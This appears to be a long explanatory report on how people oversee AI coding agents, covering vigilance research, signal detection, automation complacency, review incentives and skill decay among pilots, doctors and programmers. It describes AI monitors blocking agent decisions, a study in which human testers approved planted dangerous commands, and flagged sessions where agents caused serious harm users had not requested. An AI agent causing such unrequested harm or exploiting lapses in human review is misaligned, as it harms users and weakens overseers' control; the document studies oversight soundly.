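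Anthropic published a different measure in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. It adapted a scale from the research organization Epoch AI, on which AI "leads" a piece of work if it does most of the work while people give high-level instructions and supervise. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Yang, in *Claude已“主导”Anthropic 26% AI研发工作，3万Agent同时上岗，RSI仍未实现*, dates that figure to August and puts the February share below 1%. Claude was not fully autonomous in any of the work Anthropic measured.

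Agents also instruct one another. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that delegate hours of work to other agents. The person then makes the first request but may never see the instructions given to the agent that does the work.

*TasteVal* (2026), by Jaffe and Sherburn, directly tests whether a model can plan research better than people. It separates choosing experiments from programming them. A "Researcher", which can be a person or a model, describes in general terms what to try. An agent called the "Coder" writes and runs the code and reports the results, without knowing whether the Researcher is human. A model in the Researcher's role can read the task files and the reports and keep notes, but it can't run code or look at the Coder's program. All computing time counts against a budget, which rewards choosing informative experiments.

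Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to compare human and AI performance on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 used its computing budget 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

The experiment shows that a model can be better than experts at choosing an approach, which Anthropic's study of coding sessions counted as planning. It doesn't show that models choose better goals, because the tasks came with a goal and a way to score the result. A designer who followed Fitts's method would now let the model choose the approach, and the 70% figure would fall even if people still chose every goal.

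### How people choose what to inspect

People can't read everything, so what they know about the work depends on which parts they choose to check. *Looks Fine to Me* reports interviews with 12 regular AI users about how they make that choice. They checked more carefully when the stakes were high, and less carefully when they were in a hurry, had little interest in the task or had seen the AI do well. One user checked the AI's work at first but stopped after deciding it was doing a good job. Another tried a few functions of a finished program and moved on without reading the code.

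Some users knew they were skipping checks, and one called it a problem of discipline. Others realized it only afterward. One user found a citation to an article that didn't exist and said the discovery "snapped me out of it".

These habits are a sensible way to save effort, but they draw people's attention to faults that are easy to see. Someone who inspects an agent's work only when it fails would have had no reason to inspect the shortened booking form.

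After the interviews, an experiment with 36 programmers tested whether a visible failure makes people more careful. Participants found 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. If the result holds up, people who work with an agent that rarely fails get few reminders to check its work.

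Skill in Python also made a difference. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern fits Anthropic's finding that knowledge of the task helps people direct an agent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, so practice in delegating doesn't seem to replace that knowledge.

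### Agents that watch and start work on their own

Someone who prompts an agent at least knows what question they asked. Some agents now run continuously or on a schedule, and bring matters to people who asked nothing that day:

| Agent | What it reads | What reaches the person |
|---|---|---|
| Personal agents of nontechnical staff at Anthropic | Email and calendars | To-do lists drawn from messages, and briefings on the purpose of coming meetings |
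| An Anthropic engineer's sorting agent | Requests from other agents | The requests that it passes on |
| AWS's scheduled agent | The past 24 hours of logs | Whatever it flags as unusual |

People outside engineering also build such agents. Wallstreetcn mentions an administrative assistant at Anthropic who built one to manage schedules and sort mail. The assistant said the team was turning to higher-level coordination and planning.

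A to-do list is useful because it leaves out most of the mail, but the omitted messages may matter to someone who sets goals. For example, a message in a restaurant's inbox might say that a customer couldn't get up the stairs. It contains no request, so an agent looking for tasks might leave it out.

Some systems watch other agents and act without consulting anyone. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on research and engineering at Anthropic at the same time. Yang reports that an automatic monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 of their decisions. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion decisions from that month, so the monitor blocked more than 20,000. Yang points out that the rate counts only what the monitor stopped, so it is not an error rate. A person who reads about the blocked decisions won't know what the monitor let through.

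### Who does each stage now

The evidence is best for sessions in which a person and an agent exchange prompts, so it shows more about who acts and decides than about who gathers information. A separate table row covers checking finished work again.

| Stage | Who does it now | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | People and agents. Agents read logs, mail and other agents' requests where a team has set this up | Weak. There are examples from a few companies, but no count of how much people learn only through agents |
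| Information analysis | Increasingly agents, which summarize and sort. People read a selection | Indirect. Wilmers and colleagues show that engineers can't read everything, but not what they do read |
| Decision selection | People make most planning decisions in interactive coding, and agents make most decisions about how to carry them out | Good for interactive coding, poor for agents that work unattended. *TasteVal* shows what models can do, but not how often people let them |
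| Action implementation | Mostly agents in coding. In other office work, agents do some of it | Strong for coding, weaker elsewhere |
| Checking finished work | People and agents. Agents test and review, and people look mainly at what seems important or broken | Limited. It comes from company examples, a few interviews and one small experiment |

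## Why people miss rare problems when they watch reliable systems

People who direct agents still check some of the work, and most of what they check is fine. Someone on the booking team might approve 200 harmless changes before seeing one that breaks payments. Psychologists have studied jobs like this since the Second World War, and their experiments point to three causes of missed problems: long periods of watching, the rarity of the problems, and trust in a machine that works steadily. These causes usually occur together but need different remedies, since a shorter shift, for example, doesn't make problems more common.

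### Time on watch

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth why its radar operators missed German submarines, according to the research review *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. The operators searched their screens for small blips during long flights over the Bay of Biscay. They were well trained and had good reason to care, but they missed more blips the longer they watched.

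Mackworth reproduced the problem with a clock test, which he published in 1948. A pointer moved around a blank dial in small jumps about once a second. About 12 times each half hour, at irregular intervals, it made a double jump, and the person watching had to respond. Sessions lasted two hours. Accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a US National Research Council chapter. Researchers call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the full decrement occurred within 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of it in the first 15.

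*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews the remedies Mackworth tried for the decline in vigilance. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, although it is the cheapest remedy and probably the one most managers would try.

People are also worse at detecting problems when harmless events come faster, even if problems make up the same proportion of events. If the booking team's agents double their output and stay just as reliable, a person who tries to keep up will probably catch a smaller share of the problems.

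Researchers disagree about why attention fails. One theory is that watching is hard work that uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Another is that too little happens (underload), so the mind wanders. A more recent theory is that people still have the resources but gradually lose control over how they use them, and devote more of them to daydreaming.

The evidence doesn't clearly favor any of these explanations. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes an experiment in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the very first signal, as the resource account would predict. But when other researchers had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for hours, they found little or no decline, which fits underload better. Later work suggested that a little extra mental demand helps and more than a little does harm. The effect of Mackworth's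 telephone call is easier to explain if people had only lost focus on the task than if they had exhausted a reserve, since a short call gives a reserve little time to refill.

### Seeing less and objecting less

Suppose a reviewer on the booking team catches 80% of faulty changes in the morning and 60% in the afternoon. The reviewer may have become worse at telling faulty changes from harmless ones, or less willing to object. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to long monitoring tasks in the early 1960s, can separate these two explanations.

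The calculation uses the hit rate, which is the share of faulty changes the reviewer objects to, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless changes the reviewer objects to. According to the theory, every change arouses some suspicion. The amounts of suspicion form a bell curve for harmless changes and another of the same width, centered higher, for faulty ones. The reviewer objects when suspicion passes a threshold called the criterion.

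The distance between the centers of the two curves, in standard deviations, is the reviewer's sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. Someone who objects equally often to faulty and harmless changes has a d′ of 0. The criterion's position, measured from the center of the harmless curve, is −z(false-alarm rate).

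| Reviewer | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the morning | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 1.28 |
| Afternoon, sees less | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 1.28 |
| Afternoon, objects less | 60% | 3% | 2.13 | 1.88 |
| Afternoon, looks at only three-quarters of the changes | 60% | 7.5% | 1.69 | 1.44 |

The reviewer catches 60% of the faults on all three afternoons, so the hit rate alone can't show what went wrong. A reviewer who has become worse at spotting faults may need a rest or a clearer display. But a reviewer who can still tell good changes from bad may also let faults through, because they want stronger evidence before objecting.

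The last row shows a difficulty that Klein and Feltmate stress. Whenever this reviewer looks, he or she is exactly as perceptive and as willing to object as in the morning. But the reviewer skips a quarter of the changes, which lowers both rates, so the formulas wrongly give a lower sensitivity and a higher criterion. To tell skipping apart from real shifts in sensitivity and criterion, a researcher would need to know when the reviewer was looking.

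Psychologists have argued since 1963 about whether people on a long watch become less able to detect signals or less willing to report them. In early experiments, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that people became more reluctant to report signals but saw them just as well. Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found that sensitivity, the ability to detect signals, fell. In 1995 Judi See and colleagues pooled 42 studies and concluded that sensitivity can fall, and that how much it falls depends on features of the task such as how fast events arrive and whether people must compare each one with a standard from memory. Code review often involves both fast arrivals and comparisons from memory, though most laboratory signals are far simpler than a faulty code change.

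Klein and Feltmate note a newer challenge to the idea that sensitivity falls. People in many of these experiments gave very few false alarms, which makes d′ hard to measure. A false-alarm rate of 1% instead of 0.1% lowers d′ by 0.76, but in an experiment with a few hundred harmless events, that is a difference of only two or three responses.

### Problems that almost never occur

In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search cluttered images for tools, a task modeled on baggage screening. When half the images contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one image in 10 contained a tool, and 30% when one in 100 did. People who rarely found a tool gave up searching sooner, though the tools were no harder to see.

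In an older experiment described in Klein and Feltmate's review, people saw a row of six disks every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The researchers varied the share of rows with a larger disk from 2% to 36%. Hits and false alarms both fell as larger disks became rarer, so people were demanding more evidence before reporting one, whether or not they also got worse at seeing it.

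That can be sensible. Let p be the share of changes that are faulty. To keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible, a reviewer should object only when the evidence is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a faulty change as from a harmless one. Take a reviewer with a d′ of 2, and suppose a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm. If one change in 10 is faulty, the ideal reviewer catches about 85% of the faults. If one in 1,000 is faulty, the ideal reviewer catches only about 10% of them, while being just as alert and perceptive as before.

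If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the ideal reviewer of those same 1,000 changes goes back to catching about 84% of faults. But that reviewer also objects to 16% of the harmless changes, or about 160 false alarms for each fault. Few reviewers would keep that up, especially when they have to put up with every false alarm and the misses harm someone else.

Expectations also carry over from one period to the next. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several experiments in which people trained with frequent signals later did better than those trained with rare ones, even when signals had become rare for both groups. This is one argument for planting errors in the work, though doing so has its own drawbacks.

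### Machines that work steadily

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh tested whether people stop watching a machine that behaves consistently. Participants in a simplified flight simulator kept a target centered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges. An automatic system detected and corrected most of the engine faults, and participants had to catch those it missed.

For some participants, the system consistently handled either 14 or 9 of every 16 faults. For others, it switched between those two rates every 10 minutes. People with the constant system noticed about a third of its failures, while people with the variable one noticed about four-fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

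In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch, and they caught the failures well whether or not the reliability varied. So people had missed failures with the constant system because it let them put their attention into steering and fuel, where they thought it would do more good, not because they had become unable to see failures. Psychologists call this complacency, though it is a reasonable way to divide attention until the system fails.

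The booking team works under the conditions that led people to miss problems. Its agents are reliable from day to day, and people are usually directing one agent while another runs.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* reports similar behavior outside simulators. In the study, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 resumes, and some of the recruiters received an algorithm's recommendations. Those with the better algorithm put in less effort and judged applicants less accurately than those with the worse one. This is more troubling than the flight simulator result because making the algorithm more accurate led people to make worse decisions.

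People can check less carefully and still overrule an AI when it is right. In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people did less work of their own when the AI was confident, yet they also gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they overrated their own information. The opposite mistake, following an automated aid when it is wrong, is part of what psychologists call automation bias.

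### 1,053 people and one dangerous command each

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran most commands, and Anthropic wanted to know whether an AI checker could do better than the people who answered those requests.

Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what it described as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behavior was of interest. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran.

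| Who reviewed the command | Dangerous commands stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| AI checker | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The AI checker stopped 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers stopped only six that the AI checker let through. Letting either of them stop a command would therefore have caught 943, barely more than the AI checker alone. The AI checker's rate stayed level as sessions went on, but testers got worse. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests.

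This failure is striking because the commands were meant to be obvious. But the testers had less reason to be careful than a developer would, because the files weren't theirs and they would lose nothing if the test environment was ruined. Knowing about the evaluation might have made them more careful than usual, though they may have put the extra care into the coding.

The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to attribute to one cause. By the fiftieth request, a tester had been working for longer, had seen dozens of harmless commands and had watched the agent behave well. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been clicking quickly from the start.

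Hit rates also don't show whether the testers noticed fewer dangerous commands or became more reluctant to refuse commands, and Anthropic doesn't report their false-alarm rate, the share of harmless commands they refused. If that rate was 3% throughout, then d′, which measures how well they could tell dangerous commands from safe ones, fell from 0.93 to 0.24, and late in a session they could hardly tell the two apart. But if the rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, d′ was 0.93 both early and late, and they had only become more reluctant to refuse.

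Even in the second case, the testers couldn't have matched the AI checker by refusing more often. With a d′ of 0.93, they would have had to refuse about 62% of harmless commands to catch 89% of dangerous ones. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the AI checker blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones. The testers might have raised their d′ by reading each command properly, but the experiment doesn't show how well they would then have done.

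Anthropic also looked at people's own projects, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. An AI model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the AI checker. The experiment's result is therefore harder to dismiss as a product of its artificial setting, but users chose their own mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing different work.

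In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click without reading. That is plausible, but the approval rate alone is not enough to show it, because if 99% of requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive person would approve 99% of them.

A better clue is that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting. People can clearly still object when a decision interests them and objections are often justified. Plans also differ from commands in that a user may reject a sound plan just because they want something else. This is mildly encouraging for a team that wants to keep setting the goals, though it only covers plans that an agent chose to present.

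Many people no longer approve every command before it runs. By June 2026, about half of those who used Claude Code from the command line had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

### What it costs to pay for attention

The reviewers discussed so far try to do the job and fail. A reviewer may also conclude that careful checking isn't worth the effort.

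Suppose a careful review takes $1 worth of effort and always catches an error if there is one, and the employer rewards reviewers only for the errors they catch. If the AI errs once in 10 outputs, the reward must exceed $10 to make reviewing worthwhile. If it errs once in 1,000, the reward must exceed $1,000. The employer still pays only about $1 per review on average, because it seldom owes the reward, but it pays about $1,000 for each error found.

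This arrangement works only if the employer can tell that the employee caught something. Often the employer sees only the finished output and whether it was right. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in 2025 that, in that case, paying for accuracy becomes far more expensive as the AI improves. They called this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) sets out a model that includes Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case.

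In the model, the AI errs with probability p. The employee chooses an effort e between 0 and 1, at a personal cost of c(e), and catches an error with probability q(e). The finished output is right with probability 1 − p + p·q(e). If the employer pays R for each correct output, the employee expects to gain

R × (1 − p + p·q(e)) − c(e).

With no effort at all, the employee still earns R × (1 − p) on average, because the AI is usually right. Effort affects only the last part of the bracket. The employee keeps adding effort until the extra pay it brings equals its extra cost, which happens when

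R × p × q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ and c′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. To sustain a given level of effort, the employer must therefore pay

R = c′(e) / (p × q′(e)),

and this grows in proportion to 1/p.

Yin and colleagues' paper includes the simple forms q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If costs are in dollars, an employer who wants half of the errors caught must pay $5 for every correct output when the AI errs once in 10 outputs, and $500 when it errs once in 1,000. The employer pays nearly all of this for answers the AI got right without help.

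Yin and colleagues also prove that more elaborate rules based on accuracy have the same problem, though the guaranteed growth in payment is much slower. For an employee who doesn't mind risk, the minimum payment in their proof rises with the logarithm of 1/p. It triples when the error rate falls from one in 10 to one in 1,000, while the payment under the simple rule rises 100-fold.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that pay can't fall below zero, which rules out fines. A $500 fine for each missed error would motivate the same effort and cost the employee only 25 cents per output on average, but few people would accept such a contract. The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine, so real employers have more leverage than they do in the model.

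The general proof also requires one pay rule to work at every error rate. An employer that knows the rate can do better by judging outputs in batches. In the example with one error in 1,000, a single bonus of about $824 for 1,000 outputs without a mistake would motivate the same effort, at an average cost of 50 cents per output. But to decide whether to pay the bonus, the employer has to find out whether any of the 1,000 outputs was wrong, which is the checking it wanted to pay for.

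A firm might rationally adopt advanced AI more slowly, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton School's business journal. The last option is consistent with earlier theoretical work by the economist Susan Athey, described in Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn’t Necessarily the Best AI*, in which a better AI sometimes leaves a firm worse off because people try less.

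Experiments only partly support the pay model. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus for accuracy barely changed the overall accuracy of people who rated AI output without assistance (67.3% to 68.9%, a difference that could easily be chance), and it didn't help people who had AI assistance. However, unassisted raters with a bonus did better on the items the AI got wrong, which are the ones that matter for oversight. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) tested bonuses that changed with the situation and found that people and AI performed better together, but the work became more mentally demanding and fewer people finished their tasks. Bonuses apparently can increase attention somewhat, but neither study shows by how much when errors are as rare as one in 1,000.

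The booking team's four members run the service themselves, so they don't have to pay anyone to care about it, but their reviews still take time. If a review costs $1 of their time and one change in 1,000 is faulty, reviewing every change makes sense only if the average fault costs them more than $1,000. A broken payment page may cost that much. The lost box on the booking form probably wouldn't have seemed expensive enough to be worth searching for.

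### Is real oversight as dull as the laboratory?

The laboratory results may exaggerate the problem, because few jobs consist of watching a pointer for two hours. Someone who oversees agents reads varied material, answers colleagues and can usually ask questions.

Some of the evidence supports this objection. The complex displays with 6 to 36 sources produced little or no decline over several hours. Mackworth's telephone call restored performance, and offices are full of interruptions. In another experiment in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, people practiced a detection task for several hundred trials until it became automatic, then performed it steadily throughout the watch. An experienced reviewer may recognize certain faults automatically too.

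On the other hand, the research began with a real job. Trained crews missed submarines in wartime, despite the high stakes. *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that motivation didn't solve the problem in the laboratory clock test either. Some modern jobs also resemble the laboratory task. *Mapping between cognitive theories and psycho-physiological models of attention system performance* describes security analysts who investigate long streams of alerts about possible attacks, most of which are false alarms. Approving an agent's commands one by one seems to be a similar job.

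Interesting work also doesn't guarantee that people catch more. In the experiments with complex displays, performance hardly declined, but people missed many signals from the start. The variety that relieves boredom often comes from other tasks, and other tasks drew people's attention away from the engine gauges in 1993.

The objection is therefore strongest against the vigilance decrement and much weaker against the other two causes. A lively job with frequent breaks may keep a reviewer alert, but it doesn't make faults more common or an agent less steady. Attention also isn't enough to catch every fault. A rested reviewer with plenty of time could read the change that removed the box from the booking form, understand every line and approve it, because nothing in the code shows what customers had been using the box for.

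## How the skill to judge the work fades or never forms

Judging a change takes attention, but also knowledge and skill, which people usually keep up by doing the work themselves. Suppose three people on the booking team review a change to the payment page, and all of them miss a fault that charges some customers twice. Ana wrote payment code for years but hasn't touched it since the agents took over, and she has forgotten how double charges happen. Ben joined later and has only ever directed agents, so he never learned. Chloe knows payments well, but she was on leave when the agents switched to a new payment company, so she checks the change against the old setup.

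Ana's problem is skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. Ben never acquired the skill. Chloe lacks situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. A short briefing would be enough for Chloe, and some practice might bring Ana's skill back, but Ben would need proper training. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) also distinguishes a fourth case, a reviewer who has the skill but defers to an automated aid. Studies often record only that people did worse without the machine, a result that any of these four problems could cause.

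### What makes skills fade

In 1998 Arthur and colleagues reviewed research on how well people retain skills they don't use. Cognitive skills, and skills that depend on accuracy, faded faster than physical ones. Gan and Gan, who summarize this work, also cite a later review of safety-critical jobs, where retention depended on initial training, practice or refresher courses, and task complexity. Initial training matters partly because someone who barely learned a task can fail at it after forgetting only a little.

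All these risk factors apply to reviewing software. It is a complex cognitive task that depends on accuracy, and people like Ben may have learned it only superficially.

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than programmers have. In 2014 Casner and colleagues used a simulator to test pilots who relied on cockpit automation. The pilots had kept their physical control skills better than the cognitive skills that manual flight requires, such as knowing where the aircraft is, working out what to do next and noticing when an instrument is wrong.

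The pilots had kept their hands-on skills better than the thinking skills that manual flight requires. They were still responsible for the flight, but the automation had been doing much of that thinking. Their results are a warning about the many plans for working with agents that assume people can hand over the hands-on work and keep the thinking. People who direct agents still think, but they probably stay good only at the kinds of thinking the job still demands.

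Long experience doesn't seem to protect skills much either. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a precision approach flown by hand. Recent flying practice predicted performance better than total flight experience or time since flight school. An earlier simulator study by Ebbatson and colleagues also linked manual handling to recent flying. So hand-flying skills fade too, even if they hold up better than the thinking skills that flying requires.

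Neither study assigned pilots to fly by hand more often or less often, so pilots who often do may differ from the rest in other ways. Still, if the same holds for software, Ana's years of writing payment code are a poor guide to how well she can review it now.

### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and removes them. A standard measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Some clinics use AI systems that mark suspicious spots on the screen.

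*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 doctors at four Polish centers that introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. Once the system was in place, it was on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

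When working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 earlier examinations and 22.4% of 648 later ones. If the two groups of patients were alike, the doctors missed adenomas in about 39 of the later patients that they would have found before.

But the two groups of patients may have differed. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. Poland suspended its screening program in January 2022, however, and the centers used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients could have had fewer adenomas for reasons that age and sex don't capture. The reason for the examination was also unknown for more than a third of all patients.

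A heavier workload is another possible cause. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI, and that busier doctors may be more tired or rushed. But these figures cover only diagnostic examinations, which increased because screening had stopped, so the doctors' total workload may have grown much less.

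Osmani also doubted that doctors with so much experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggested that they had changed their habits instead. They might, for example, have got used to waiting for the AI's marks. An earlier experiment, which Budzyń and colleagues cite, found that doctors moved their eyes less when AI was helping them. A habit should be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but either could lead a doctor to miss an adenoma. The length of each inspection would have been a useful clue, but the centers' data didn't include it.

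Even with AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, down from 28.4% before they had any AI. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors had got worse and the AI made up for only part of the loss. They add that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI by comparing it with doctors whose unaided work had already got worse. But the rates with and without AI would also both have fallen if the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the study can't separate these explanations.

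Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, suggested that the doctors might be reallocating their skill. When a tool reliably spots growths, doctors practice spotting them less and may put more care into exposing the whole lining of the bowel or deciding what to do about a growth. They argued that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals don't preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before, 0.063 after), which fits this idea, but these growths are too rare for the comparison to provide much evidence.

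In the same exchange of letters, Budzyń and two colleagues described their study as a way to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies found no general decline

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones:

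| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. Their later rate of 36.3% was higher than in the first phase, but they were seeing older patients by then, and the difference almost disappeared after adjustment. The experienced doctors did about equally well in all three phases. For them, the data are compatible with anything from a 24% fall in the odds of finding a polyp to a 12% rise. That range only just excludes a fall as large as the Polish one.

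The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it. They may not have relied on it much, in which case it is unlikely to have weakened their skill.

Pedersen and colleagues offer another explanation. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when their unaided work got worse, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect might therefore last only while people keep using the tool. If so, it looks more like a habit than like Ana's forgotten knowledge.

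Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) doesn't fit that explanation well. For three years, half of the examination rooms at one hospital had AI and half did not. Detection didn't decline in the rooms without AI. Doctors who had been good at finding adenomas kept improving without AI, and the weaker ones stayed about the same. The comparison covered 4,712 examinations by 53 doctors, according to the journal's *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It wasn't randomized, and doctors may improve over three years for other reasons, which could hide some loss of skill.

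I would bet against a large decline in most clinics that use this kind of AI. It also changes doctors' work less than coding agents change programmers' work, because the doctor still steers the camera and looks at the same picture whether the AI is on or off. The booking team's reviewers may not look at most of the code. Colonoscopy could therefore give doctors enough practice to keep their skills, and the reassuring results may not carry over to work that agents do from start to finish.

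### Learning with an assistant that can do the task

Ben's problem is easier to study, because researchers can teach people something new and see how much they learn. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Half, chosen at random, could get help from an AI chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone could search the web.

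The participants had 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that prints each passing second while other parts of the program run, and then a function that fetches records and handles missing ones. Afterward they took a 14-question quiz without AI, in which they had to find errors, explain what code does and show that they understood the main ideas behind Trio.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz. The difference is about 0.74 standard deviations, so if the scores follow a bell curve, the average participant without AI did better than about 77% of the AI group. The AI group wasn't significantly faster, but everyone in it finished both tasks, while four of the 26 people without AI did not.

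The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and more of their errors concerned Trio itself. They had to work out what had gone wrong, and Shen and Tamkin think this is how they learned. If that is right, an assistant that prevents errors also gives people less practice in dealing with them.

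Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using AI:

| How people used AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
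| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly check or repair their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

Weighted by size, the six groups average about 51%. People without AI scored about 66%, roughly 15 percentage points higher than the AI group. The 12 people in the top three rows averaged 69%, so they learned about as much as people who had no AI. Copying the code out by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to the scores. The top three groups all tried to understand the code.

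This is encouraging, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and the groups were tiny. Those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or better programmers to begin with. The experiment shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that Ben would score 65% if his manager told him to ask only about concepts.

The participants also had little reason to learn Trio, since they received a flat $150 and were told to finish as fast as possible. They took the quiz right away, so nobody knows what they remembered a month later. At work, people may try harder to understand a tool they will need again, or they may be in just as much of a hurry. Shen and Tamkin didn't test agents, but they plausibly expect that agents would reduce learning further because they need less human participation than a chat assistant.

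In one of their early trials, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did in another with stricter instructions. A company that tells its engineers to do some work by hand might find that some of them still use AI.

Shen and Tamkin's participants had never used Trio before the experiment, so they had no skill in it to lose, although the paper describes an "erosion" of skills. The experiment studied people like Ben and didn't measure how quickly someone like Ana forgets.

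### What happens over longer periods

Other studies from 2026 also find that the effect depends on whether AI replaces a person's own thinking. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports an experiment where people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI help if they asked for it, then alone again. Their skill grew less when the help had replaced their own reasoning. Participants again decided how much help to request, and the experiment measured only short-term learning.

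*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) covers a much longer period, following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces doesn't enforce a limit on AI. Yao linked its users to the entrants of two major international competitions that ban AI and supervise people in person.

Yao argues that two programmers can produce the same work with AI even though only one of them still practices, and that a supervised contest can show which one, but their online results can't. The data fit this account, in which qualifying rounds let through people who use AI alongside practice and exclude those who use it instead. But the programmers who kept practicing may also have been more talented or determined, and competitors at this level are unusual. This matters for the booking team because finished work is weak evidence of the skill of the person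 who submitted it.

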